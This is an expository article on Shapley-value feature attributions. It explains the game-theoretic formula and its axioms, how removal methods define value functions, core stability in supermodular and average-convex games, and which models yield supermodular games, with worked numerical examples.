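# When Shapley Attributions Are Stable: Supermodular Feature Interactions and Adversarial, Biased or Nonconvex Models

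## What does a Shapley attribution divide, and among whom?

A feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by assigning each input feature a numerical share of it. If a model scores loan applications using income, age and account balance, the attribution divides an applicant's score into the points that come from each feature. A Shapley attribution computes these shares with a rule from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how players can divide what they produce together. The rule is applied by treating the features as the players and the model's output as the amount to be divided.

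The mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in the early 1950s with people in mind. Several researchers later applied it to statistical models, but it became common through SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) and published with code. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) counts SHAP among the most widely used methods for explaining a model after training.

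### The game and the formula

A cooperative game consists of a set of players N and a value function v, which assigns a number v(S) to every coalition S, or subset of the players. With n players there are 2ⁿ coalitions, including the empty one and N itself.

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, used a market in gloves as an example. Each player owns one left glove or one right glove. A pair sells for a dollar and an odd glove is worthless, so v(S) is the number of pairs S can put together. Suppose the only players are L, who owns a left glove, and R1 and R2, who each own a right glove. Then v(S) is 1 if S contains L and at least one of the others, and 0 otherwise.

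The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S is the change in value when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). R1 adds a dollar to the coalition {L} but nothing to {L, R2}, which already has its pair. So the worth of R1 depends on who is there first, and Shapley's solution was to average over every possible order of arrival:

φ_i = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)],

where P is the set of players who arrive before i in the order at hand. Three players can arrive in six orders. R1 completes a pair in only one of them (L, R1, R2) and so receives 1/6 of a dollar. R2 also receives 1/6. L completes a pair except when arriving first, and receives 2/3.

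Many orders put the same players ahead of i. If S is a coalition without i, exactly |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! orders have the members of S, and nobody else, in front of i. Grouping those orders gives the subset form of the same formula:

φ_i = the sum, over all coalitions S without i, of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The weights give every coalition size from 0 to n − 1 the same total weight. Acharya and de Raaij (2026) point out in *Feature Attribution*, lecture notes from Harvard, that a plain average over all coalitions would instead put nearly all of the weight on coalitions with about half the players. Game theorists call that average the Banzhaf value, and its shares do not in general add up to v(N).

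### Four axioms

The usual case for the Shapley value is a uniqueness theorem. Only one rule satisfies these four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N), or to v(N) − v(∅) when the empty coalition has a value of its own. An explanation must then account for the whole difference between the prediction and the starting point. The Shapley value satisfies this because the marginal contributions along any single order telescope to v(N) − v(∅).
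- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them receive equal shares. An explanation may not favour one of two interchangeable features.
- Null player: a player who never changes the value of any coalition receives zero. A feature that makes no difference gets no credit.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two games, each player's share is the sum of the shares in the two. For a score that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, one can explain each tree and add the explanations.

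Additivity is the disputed axiom. Acharya and de Raaij find symmetry and the null-player property easy to defend, but concede that a reasonable rule might lack additivity. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, defend additivity by arguing that an attribution forces a model into linear form anyway, so it should preserve any linear structure the model already has. Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula using consistency instead of additivity. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same in every coalition, that feature's attribution must not fall.

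### How to take a feature away

This applies to a model only once we define v(S). A loan model trained on income, age and balance needs all three numbers to produce a score, so we can't simply leave income out. The features in S keep their values from the input x being explained, and the absent features need stand-ins. There are three common ways to choose the stand-ins, which Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) compare at length in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*.

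The simplest way to supply the absent values is to take them from a fixed reference input, the baseline b: v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest). In image classification, this means masking. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) keeps the pixels in S, overwrites the others with a fixed baseline, and takes v(S) to be the classifier's raw score for one chosen class. The method is exact and needs little compute, but its results depend heavily on b. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model with gender as one input and a baseline of all zeros. The attribution to gender is 0 under one numerical coding and −10 under the opposite coding, for the same person and an equivalent model.

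Marginal removal uses many baselines instead of one. It draws the absent features from the data without regard to the kept ones and averages the model's output over the draws: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. The resulting attribution is the average of the single-baseline attributions over those draws. However, this method can pair one person's weight with another person's body mass index (BMI), and so test the model on people who could not exist.

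Conditional removal draws the absent features from their distribution given the kept ones: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. This makes the feature combinations realistic, but the expectation is hard to estimate. Chen and colleagues note that a dataset has very few people who are exactly 5.879 feet tall, perhaps only the one whose prediction needs explaining. Conditional removal can also credit features the model does not use if they correlate with features it does use. They cite a mortality risk model that does not use BMI. Conditional removal gave BMI high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model uses.

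In the conditional game, a feature that the model ignores can still receive credit, as a small example from Sundararajan and Najmi shows. Let the model be f = y², with a second feature x that it ignores. The input is x = 5, y = 5, and it is the only data point with either of those values. All other points have outputs of 1 or 4, averaging 2.5. Learning that x = 5 is enough to identify the point, so the expected output jumps from about 2.5 to 25. Learning that y = 5 has the same effect, so each feature receives half of the 22.5 increase. This does not breach the null-player axiom, because knowing x changes the expected output and x is therefore not a null player in the game. But the axiom does not guarantee zero credit for a feature that the model ignores.

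So each removal method defines a different game with its own Shapley value, and the uniqueness theorem does not determine which game to use. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the marginal and conditional games agree only when the features are independent, and they describe the value function as often the most consequential choice. Reported "SHAP values" may come from either game. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but, to make the computation feasible, suggested approximating these as if the features were independent, which amounts to marginal removal.

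Chen and colleagues recommend marginal removal for finding which inputs the model's formula uses, and conditional removal for finding which inputs carry information about its output. That seems sensible, provided people who report an attribution name the removal method.

The quantity to be divided is also a choice. It is usually a single prediction, but *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (Delbianco and Tohmé, 2026) divides the variance of a model's predictions over a whole sample, and defines v(S) as the variance that remains when only the features in S vary. The players can be groups of features, such as patches of an image, or individual training examples.

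### Interactions and dividends

In the glove market L and R1 need each other, while R1 and R2 compete. The interaction I_ij(T) measures this. Take a coalition T that contains neither i nor j, and compare what i adds when j is present with what i adds when j is absent:

I_ij(T) = [v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {j})] − [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)].

A positive number means that i and j are complements in the presence of T, and a negative number means that they are substitutes. Swapping i and j does not change the number. With T empty, L and R1 have an interaction of 1. A pair's interaction can depend on T. The two right-glove owners, R1 and R2, have an interaction of 0 when T is empty, because right gloves are worth nothing without a left one. When T = {L}, their interaction is −1, because R1 adds a dollar if R2 is absent and nothing if R2 is present. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation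 of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, call this quantity the "discrete derivative" and define it for larger groups as well as pairs.

A second way to describe a game is to split its values into pieces, each belonging to one coalition. The Harsanyi dividend d(T), after the economist John Harsanyi, is the part of the value that arises only when all members of T are present together. To compute it, start from v(T) and subtract the dividends of all smaller coalitions inside T. It is simplest to set v(∅) = 0 first, by subtracting the starting value from every coalition, which leaves all marginal contributions as they were. A single player's dividend is then v({i}), a pair's is v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}), and in general

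d(T) = the sum, over all R inside T, of (−1)^(|T| − |R|) × v(R).

The dividends of all coalitions inside S add up to v(S). In the glove market, the pairs {L, R1} and {L, R2} each have a dividend of 1. The full group has a dividend of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because one left glove cannot make two pairs. The interaction I_ij(T) is also a sum of dividends. It adds up d over every coalition inside T ∪ {i, j} that contains both i and j.

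The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among its members. To see why, let the players arrive in random order. The dividend d(T) appears at the moment the last member of T arrives, and that member collects all of it. Each of the |T| members is equally likely to be last, so each collects d(T)/|T| on average. Hence

φ_i = the sum, over all coalitions T that contain i, of d(T)/|T|.

For L this gives 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and for R1 it gives 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, the same numbers as before.

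The axioms also imply this equal split. In a game whose only dividend is d(T), the members of T are interchangeable and everyone else is a null player, so efficiency and symmetry force an equal split among the members of T. Every game is a sum of such games, so additivity extends the result to all games, and no other rule satisfies all four axioms. The axioms don't establish that an equal split is meaningful for features. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, point out that any fixed set of non-negative weights adding up to one within each coalition would also divide the whole total. They regard efficiency as the one axiom that matters for explaining models.

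### A worked example

Il Idrissi and colleagues use a model with two features and one product term, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. For the input x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the output is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5.

With a baseline of zero for both features, the output is 0 when both are absent, 2 with only x₁ present, 1 with only x₂ present, and 5 with both. If x₁ arrives first, it adds 2 and x₂ then adds 3. If x₂ arrives first, it adds 1 and x₁ then adds 4. The averages are 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, which sum to 5. The dividends give the same attributions. They are 2 for x₁ alone, 1 for x₂ alone, and 2 for the pair, which comes from the product term and is split equally between them.

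Now suppose that in the data both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The other two removal methods then give different games for the same model and input.

| Removal method | Output, both absent | Only x₁ present | Only x₂ present | Both present | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
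| Marginal | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3.75 | 0.75 |

The marginal shares are close to the baseline ones, but they sum to 4.5 because the starting point is now the average output over the data, 0.5. The conditional shares have the same sum but are much more uneven. Given x₁ = 2, the best guess for x₂ is 1, which is its true value, so the expected output is 5 and then learning x₂ adds nothing. The interaction between the two features is +2 in the baseline game and −1.5 in the conditional game, so whether they count as complements depends on the removal method.

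Il Idrissi and colleagues consider the conditional answer unfaithful to the model's formula. They prefer a value function built from a different kind of projection, which gives 3 and 2 here regardless of the correlation.

### Stability and fairness, two meanings each

"Stability" has one meaning in game theory and another in most of the literature on explanations. In game theory, a division is stable if no coalition receives less than its own value, and the set of all such divisions is the core. Nagarajan and colleagues use the word in this sense, called coalitional stability. The Shapley value does not guarantee it. Delbianco and Tohmé write that the Shapley value rests on fairness axioms and "is not a stability concept". For example, L and R1 can earn a dollar between them, but the Shapley value gives them 2/3 + 1/6, or about 83 cents.

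Elsewhere, "stability" usually refers to the effect of small changes. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) cites the common definition, which is how similar the explanations are for similar instances. Günther and colleagues use the word similarly, asking whether SHAP values stay nearly the same for nearby inputs. Robustness is a clearer name for this property. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) makes it precise by bounding the change in the attribution by a constant times the change in the input. The constant depends on the model and the removal method, and a similar bound covers small changes to the model.

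A division can be robust without being stable. If the price of a pair of gloves rises from $1.00 to $1.01, every share in the glove market rises by one per cent, so the division is robust to the price. But L and R1 together still receive less than they could earn by selling their pair on their own.

The Shapley axioms are about dividing credit fairly among players, whereas fairness in machine learning normally concerns how a model treats people, for instance whether it makes the same kinds of error at the same rates for different groups. *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (2023) separates the two explicitly, because its method uses Shapley values to measure how much each training example contributes to a model's fairness towards groups. If a lender's model marks down applicants for their sex, an attribution can satisfy all four axioms and divide the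 credit for the score fairly without making the score any less discriminatory.

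## Why is the Shapley value stable when features are complements?

In the glove market, the Shapley value gives L and R1 less than they can earn together because the two owners of right gloves compete once L is present, which makes their interaction negative. Shapley proved in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* (1965) that every coalition receives at least what it can earn alone in a game without negative interactions. He later published the result in a journal as *Cores of convex games* (1971). For a model, this means that if features only ever reinforce one another, a Shapley attribution credits every group of features with at least what that group adds to the output alone.

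### Three definitions of a supermodular game

Shapley called these games convex. The other common name, supermodular, avoids a confusion with convex functions, since the model being explained can have any shape. Three definitions are equivalent:

- Set inequality: v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for all coalitions S and T.
- Rising marginal contributions: if S lies inside T and player i is outside T, then v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≤ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T).
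- Non-negative interactions: I_ij(T) ≥ 0 for every pair i, j and every coalition T that contains neither.

In *Cores of Convex Games*, lecture slides on Shapley's article, Oyama (2023) proves that the set inequality and rising marginal contributions are equivalent. Applying the inequality to S ∪ {i} and T, whose union is T ∪ {i} and whose intersection is S, gives v(T ∪ {i}) + v(S) ≥ v(S ∪ {i}) + v(T). Rearranging this shows that marginal contributions rise. For the other direction, add the players who are in S but not in T one at a time to S ∩ T, then in the same order to T. Each player joins a larger coalition the second time and so adds at least as much. Summing the additions gives v(S) − v(S ∩ T) ≤ v(S ∪ T) − v(T), which rearranges to the set inequality.

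Oyama leaves the equivalence with nonnegative interactions as an exercise. If marginal contributions never fall as the coalition grows, adding j cannot lower i's marginal contribution, so no interaction is negative. Conversely, if adding any single feature never lowers i's marginal contribution, then adding several one after another cannot lower it either.

The interaction form is convenient for checking a game by computer, but the number of interactions grows quickly, from 6 with three features to 11,520 with ten.

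Since interactions are sums of dividends, a game is supermodular if no coalition of two or more players has a negative dividend. But a game can also be supermodular when such a coalition does have a negative dividend. Suppose that single players are worth nothing, every pair is worth 4, and all three players together are worth 10. The dividend of the full group is 10 − 12 = −2, but each pair's interaction is still positive, at 4 without the third player and 2 with that player present.

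### The core and the proof

A division gives each player i a share x_i, which may be negative, and gives the members of a coalition S a total of x(S). The division is in the core if x(N) = v(N) and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S. The excess of S is v(S) − x(S), so no coalition has a positive excess in a core division. As before, v(∅) = 0.

Shapley's proof starts with a single order of arrival. Number the players by when they arrive, and give each player k the marginal contribution at that moment:

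m_k = v({1, …, k}) − v({1, …, k − 1}).

These amounts telescope to v(N), so the total is right. Now let k be a member of any coalition S. The players present when k arrives may include some who are outside S. If only the earlier members of S had been present, k would have added at most m_k, because in a supermodular game a player adds no more to a smaller coalition. Summed over all the members of S, these contributions to the earlier members telescope to v(S), so S receives at least v(S). The division from this order is therefore in the core.

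The same argument works for all n! orders, so each of these divisions gives S at least v(S). The Shapley value is their average, so it also gives S at least v(S).

Supermodularity is also necessary for every order to give a division in the core. Suppose that I_ij(T) is negative for some i, j and T. Let the members of T arrive first, followed by i, then j, then everyone else. The coalition T ∪ {j} receives v(T) + v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}), which is less than v(T ∪ {j}) by |I_ij(T)|, so the division from this order is outside the core. The Shapley value may still be in the core, because it averages over all the orders and the others may make up the shortfall.

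### A game with shares of 5, 3 and 1

When the model f = 2x₁ + 4x₁x₂ + 3x₁x₂x₃ is explained at the input (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, its dividends are d(1) = 2, d(12) = 4 and d(123) = 3, and all the others are zero. Feature 1 alone is worth 2, features 1 and 2 together are worth 6, features 1 and 3 together are worth 2, and the full set is worth 9. Features 2 and 3 are worth nothing, separately or together. The game is supermodular because no dividend is negative.

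| Order of arrival | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The dividends give the same shares: 2 + 4/2 + 3/3 = 5 for feature 1, 4/2 + 3/3 = 3 for feature 2, and 3/3 = 1 for feature 3.

Every coalition receives at least its own value. Features 1 and 2 receive 8 and are worth 6, features 1 and 3 receive 6 and are worth 2, and features 2 and 3 receive 4 and are worth nothing. Each feature alone also receives more than its own value. The reason is simple when no dividend is negative. A coalition receives all the dividends that arise inside it, which add up to its value, plus a share of any dividend that arises jointly with features outside it.

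Each row of the table is in the core too, including the one that gives all 9 points to feature 1. Oyama proves that in a supermodular game these order-by-order divisions are exactly the corners of the core, and that the core consists of all their weighted averages. The Shapley value is the centre of gravity of these corners, as descriptions of Shapley's result often say, but only if each corner counts once for every order that leads to it. This example has four distinct corners, and their unweighted average of 4.75, 2.75 and 1.5 differs from the Shapley value.

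### How far each share can move

Two of the core's inequalities limit what a single player can receive. The coalition {i} must receive at least v({i}), which is a lower limit on x_i. Everyone except i must together receive at least v(N without i), and whatever they receive is not available to i. Hence, in any game,

v({i}) ≤ x_i ≤ v(N) − v(N without i) for every division in the core.

In a supermodular game, i receives v({i}) if it arrives first and v(N) − v(N without i) if it arrives last. Both orders give core divisions, so these two limits are the exact ends of i's range. Delbianco and Tohmé call such a range a stability band and recommend reporting it next to the attribution.

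In the example, feature 1 can receive anything from 2 to 9, feature 2 from 0 to 7, and feature 3 from 0 to 3. The shares cannot all reach their maximum at once, because they must add up to 9. The width of each range is the sum of the dividends the feature produces jointly with others. For feature 3, that width is the 3 points that need all three features.

Each range covers the shares a feature can receive when the credit is divided without leaving any coalition short. The model and the input are fixed, so the range does not reflect sampling error. When the range is wide, stability does little to determine the right share. Feature 2, for example, could receive 0 or 7 without any coalition being under-credited. The theorem therefore shows that the Shapley value does not under-credit any coalition when features are complements, but it does not show that the Shapley value is the best attribution,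 because many other attributions also meet this condition in strongly supermodular games.

### When two features overlap

If two features largely duplicate each other, each might be worth 4 alone while the pair is worth 5. Their interaction is then 5 − 4 − 4 = −3. Whichever feature is added first contributes 4 and the other contributes 1, so each has a Shapley value of 2.5, which is 1.5 less than it is worth alone.

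No other division can fix this. A core division would have to give each feature at least 4, or 8 in total, but there are only 5 points to divide, so the core is empty. The best one can do is spread the shortfall evenly, which the Shapley value already does here. The least core and the nucleolus extend that idea to larger games.

### Weaker conditions

Nagarajan and colleagues think supermodularity is unlikely to hold in natural settings, particularly in computer vision, so it matters whether a weaker condition would be enough for stability.

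With three players, superadditivity is too weak to guarantee that the Shapley value is in the core. It requires v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) only when S and T have no members in common, so two separate groups never lose by merging. Every supermodular game is superadditive, and with only two players the conditions are the same. The glove market is superadditive because pooling gloves never destroys a pair, but its Shapley value is outside the core, which contains only the division that gives the whole dollar to L. Acharya and de Raaij give an example with the same numbers, a parliament in which one party has two seats, two parties have one each, and a bill needs three votes. If the three parties were equal and any two could pass a bill, the game would still be superadditive but its core would be empty.

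Dehez and Pacini (2024), in *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core*, show that the Shapley value of a superadditive three-player game is in the core if and only if every player meets one condition. The player's marginal contribution to the other two together must be at least the average of their marginal contribution to the empty coalition and their mean marginal contribution to the two single-player coalitions. A player's marginal contributions can therefore fall as the coalition grows, provided that the last one is high enough.

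In their example, the three players are worth 25, 15 and 20 alone. Players 1 and 2 are worth 40 together, players 1 and 3 are worth 69, and players 2 and 3 are worth 66. The outcome depends on z, the value of all three:

| Value of all three, z | Core | Shapley value in the core? | Supermodular? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 91 | Empty | No | No |
| 91 to just under 97 | Not empty | No | No |
| 97 to just under 115 | Not empty | Yes | No |
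| 115 or more | Not empty | Yes | Yes |

At z = 97, the Shapley shares are 31, 24.5 and 41.5, and players 2 and 3 receive exactly the 66 they are worth together.

Dehez and Pacini also calculate how common each case is. They rescale every game so that single players are worth 0 and the full group is worth 1, and treat all possible values of the pairs as equally likely. Among superadditive three-player games with a non-empty core, 64% have their Shapley value in the core, but only 30% are supermodular. Their volumes imply that about two-thirds of the supermodular games have no negative dividends. They report this share as 20%, which is the proportion among all the superadditive games with a non-empty core. These percentages are for three-player games drawn uniformly, and a fitted model with dozens of features could behave quite differently.

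For any number of players, the best-known weaker condition is average convexity, which Inarra and Usategui (1993), in *The Shapley Value and Average Convex Games*, introduced. Supermodularity requires each player's marginal contribution to rise as the coalition grows. Average convexity requires this only of the total over the members of the smaller coalition. For every S inside T,

the sum over i in S of [v(S) − v(S without i)] ≤ the sum over i in S of [v(T) − v(T without i)].

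Under average convexity, one member's marginal contribution may fall as a coalition grows if the other members' contributions rise enough to compensate. *Weighted average-convexity and Shapley values* (Skoda and Venel, 2023) gives a three-player game in which the full group is worth 2, players 1 and 2 are worth 1.5, players 2 and 3 are worth 1, and every other coalition is worth nothing. Players 1 and 3 have an interaction of −0.5 when player 2 is present, so the game is not supermodular, but it is average convex. When player 3 joins players 1 and 2, player 1's marginal contribution falls from 1.5 to 1 and player 2's rises from 1.5 to 2, so their total stays at 3. The Shapley values of players 1, 2 and 3 are 7/12, 13/12 and 4/12. Players 1 and 2 together receive about 1.67, and players 2 and 3 about 1.42, so each pair receives more than it is worth on its own.

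Skoda and Venel's proof, which they give for a more general weighted version, goes up one player at a time. In a random order, each of the n players is equally likely to arrive last. If i is last, i receives v(N) − v(N without i). If someone else, k, is last, then i's expected share is its Shapley value in the game without k. Suppose the theorem already holds for games with n − 1 players. Then whenever k is outside a coalition T, the members of T receive at least v(T) on average, and whenever k is in T, the remaining members receive at least v(T without k). Adding up the cases gives

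n × φ(T) ≥ the sum over i in T of [v(N) − v(N without i) + v(T without i)] + (n − |T|) × v(T).

Average convexity implies that replacing v(N) − v(N without i) with v(T) − v(T without i) cannot increase the sum. The v(T without i) terms then cancel, leaving n × v(T) on the right, so T receives at least v(T).

Average convexity is only a sufficient condition. Inarra and Usategui define a broader class, the partially average convex games, which need not be superadditive but still have their Shapley value in the core. Exact conditions also exist for any number of players, but they require one inequality per coalition and restate φ(S) ≥ v(S). For a given model, it's simpler to compute the attribution and check the coalitions directly.

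### Features cannot walk out

Core stability makes sense for people. L and R1, for example, have a reason to sell their pair on their own. One objection is that the core solves a problem features don't have, because features such as income and account balance cannot leave a loan model and have no stake in how an explanation divides the score.

The literature sometimes treats features as if they could choose whether to join a coalition. Tripathi, Hemachandra and Trivedi (2020), in *Interpretable feature subset selection*, treat features as players who reduce a classifier's training error. They motivate their method with a dominant feature, such as blood sugar in a diabetes dataset, that demands a payoff before it will join the others. They also cite stability in coalition formation as an advantage of the Shapley value in convex games. But features make no such choice, because the analyst decides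 which ones go into the classifier.

Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, say they were the first to propose the core for explaining machine-learning models. They apply the opting-out argument mainly to people who supply data or annotate features, since an underpaid group of suppliers really can withhold its work. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) likewise treats core shares as the prices that keep data providers willing to participate. Yan and Procaccia also cite behavioural studies in which the core predicted how people divide payments in markets, with weaker support for the Shapley value. These studies are decent evidence about what people consider a fair payment, but much weaker evidence about what helps them understand a prediction.

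The better reply doesn't rely on motives. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) defines the excess as the amount by which a coalition's worth exceeds what it receives. For features, this is the gap between what a group adds to the output when the other features are absent and the credit it receives in the explanation. In the overlap example, a chart of Shapley values shows 2.5 for each feature, and a reader could easily conclude that either one alone would raise the score by 2.5, when it would actually raise it by 4. The excess of 1.5 is the size of that mistake, whether or not features are thought of as players.

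I find this reply a convincing reason to compute excesses, but it does not show that a good attribution must be in the core. A Shapley value averages over contexts, while a group's value describes only the context where all other features are absent, so the two can differ without either being wrong. Yan and Procaccia's principle that each group should get its dues is a further assumption about what credit is for.

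The reply also depends on v(S) being meaningful for the group S. *Explainability is NOT a Game* argues generally that every coalition is acceptable in game theory, but some sets of features should not count in an explanation.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) identifies including such sets as one cause of misleading Shapley values. The core is at least as vulnerable to this problem because it has an inequality for every coalition, so one unrealistic masked input with a high score can make an attribution look unstable.

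Stability also depends on which features are included as players. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that under conditional removal, adding an exact copy of a feature changes the attributions even though the model's predictions on real data stay the same. The copy can also destroy stability. Suppose that features A and B are worth 2 each alone and 6 together. Each receives 3, and this division is in the core. If we add C, a copy of B, the Shapley values become 10/3 for A and 4/3 each for B and C. A and B together are still worth 6 but now receive only 4.67, and the core is empty. The excess of 1.33 arises because A and B suffice without C, so it isn't evidence that the model treats A and B differently than before.

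Whether an attribution is in the core also depends on which score it explains. *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari, 2018) distinguishes the core, which suits gains, from the anticore, which suits costs. The anticore reverses the core's inequalities, so no coalition is charged more than its own cost. In a two-class model that scores applicants in log-odds, the score for rejection is minus the score for approval, so switching between them flips the sign of every Shapley value and every interaction. If the 5-3-1 game explains approval, features 1 and 2 are together worth 6 and receive 8. If it explains rejection, they are worth −6 and receive −8, which gives the pair an excess of 2 and puts the attribution outside the core. The explanation contains the same information either way, so anyone who reports that an attribution is in the core should also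 report which score it explains.

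## Which models and value functions produce supermodular games?

The stability guarantee requires every interaction to be non-negative. Their signs depend on the model, the input, the baseline and the value function, so the same fitted model can give a supermodular game for one applicant and a submodular game for another. In a submodular game no interaction is positive, so a feature's marginal contribution never rises as the coalition grows.

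### Convex functions and convex games

A convex model need not produce a convex game. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Convexity depends partly on how the output curves as a single feature changes, but that curvature does not affect interactions between two features.

The larger of two numbers, max(x₁, x₂), is a convex function, and the smaller, min(x₁, x₂), is concave. With a baseline of zeros, their games are the reverse of what those names suggest:

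| Model | Input | Only x₁ present | Only x₂ present | Both present | Interaction | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(x₁, x₂) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| min(x₁, x₂) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| (x₁ + x₂)² | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 4 | +2 | 2, 2 |
| (x₁ + x₂)² | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0, 0 |

For two yes-or-no features, max is 1 if either feature is 1, and min is 1 only if both are. Both functions give the same Shapley values, but those values are in the core only for min. The squared sum is convex, but the interaction between its features changes sign when one feature moves down from the baseline instead of up. At (1, −1), each feature alone raises the output by 1, but together they cancel, so both get a Shapley value of zero.

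### The cross-derivative condition

For a smooth model with a fixed baseline b, the sign of an interaction follows from one second derivative. Set the features in T to their input values and all the others, apart from i and j, to their baseline values. Write g(s, t) for the output when feature i has the value s and feature j has the value t. Then

I_ij(T) = g(x_i, x_j) − g(b_i, x_j) − g(x_i, b_j) + g(b_i, b_j).

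For any fixed t, the difference g(x_i, t) − g(b_i, t) is the integral of ∂g/∂s as s runs from b_i to x_i. The interaction is the change in that difference as t goes from b_j to x_j, which adds a second integral, over t. A double integral equals the size of the region times the average of the function over it, so

I_ij(T) = (x_i − b_i)(x_j − b_j) × the average of ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j over the rectangle between baseline and input.

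The game is therefore supermodular if (x_i − b_i)(x_j − b_j) × ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j is non-negative for every pair of features, everywhere between b and x. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the interactions depend only on averages of the cross-derivative. For the squared sum, the cross-derivative is 2 everywhere. The product of the two moves is 1 at the input (1, 1) and −1 at (1, −1), which gives the interactions of +2 and −2 in the table.

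If every feature moves up from the baseline, whether the game is supermodular depends only on the model's cross-derivatives. *Continuous Submodular Function Maximization* (2020) states the mirror-image result that a smooth function is submodular if and only if no off-diagonal entry of its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is positive. For supermodularity, no off-diagonal entry can be negative. The diagonal entries, which describe curvature along a single feature, can be anything. Convexity constrains the whole matrix, including the diagonal, so the two properties overlap but neither implies the other. For example, x₁x₂ is supermodular because its cross-derivative is 1, but it is neither convex nor concave.

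Decision trees have no useful derivatives, because their output is flat except where it jumps. *Submodular Functions* (2015) gives an equivalent definition that works for trees, using finite steps in two features and the same four-term difference. It also shows that sums and positive multiples of submodular functions are submodular, and the same holds for supermodular functions. So a sum of "both are needed" rules with positive weights is supermodular when the input meets all the conditions and the baseline meets none. Adding a single "either one is enough" rule can make the sum no longer supermodular, unless other rules outweigh its negative interaction.

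A model whose output rises with every feature need not produce a supermodular game, and max is a counterexample. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, use a much stronger condition called Δ-monotonicity, which requires every dividend to be non-negative whenever no feature moves down from the baseline. For a smooth model, this means that mixed derivatives of every order are non-negative, not just the pairwise ones. They prove that each feature's Shapley value then lies between its own dividend and the sum of all the dividends it takes part in. These bounds are the smallest and largest values the feature can receive in the core, so supermodularity is enough for this result.

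The model f = 4(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) − 2x₁x₂x₃, explained at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, shows the difference between the two conditions. It reproduces the earlier game in which every pair is worth 4 and all three features together are worth 10. The cross-derivative for features 1 and 2 is 4 − 2x₃, which is at least 2, so the game is supermodular. But the third-order derivative is −2, so the model is not Δ-monotone.

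### Logistic regression on either side of 50%

Many models apply a function g to a weighted sum, so f = g(w₁x₁ + … + w_nx_n) and the cross-derivative for features i and j is w_i w_j g″. Let z_i = w_i(x_i − b_i) be the amount that feature i adds to the sum relative to its baseline b_i. If g″ keeps one sign over the relevant range, the interaction of i and j has the sign of z_i z_j g″. Features that push the sum in the same direction are therefore complements where g is convex and substitutes where it is concave.

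Logistic regression does both. Its weighted sum is the log-odds of the outcome, and the curve that turns log-odds into a probability bends upwards below 50% and downwards above it. Take two features that each add 2 to the log-odds:

| Baseline probability | With one feature | With both | One feature alone adds | Both add | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 11.9% | 50.0% | 10.1 points | 48.2 points | 24.1 points |
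| 50.0% | 88.1% | 98.2% | 38.1 points | 48.2 points | 24.1 points |

A chart of Shapley values would look identical in the two cases. When the prediction starts at 1.8%, each feature receives more than it adds alone, and the attribution is in the core. If it starts at 50%, each receives 14 points less than it adds alone. The core is then empty, because it would have to give each feature at least 38.1 points from a total of only 48.2. The curve flattens near 100%, which is a simple case of the saturation that also occurs in deep networks.

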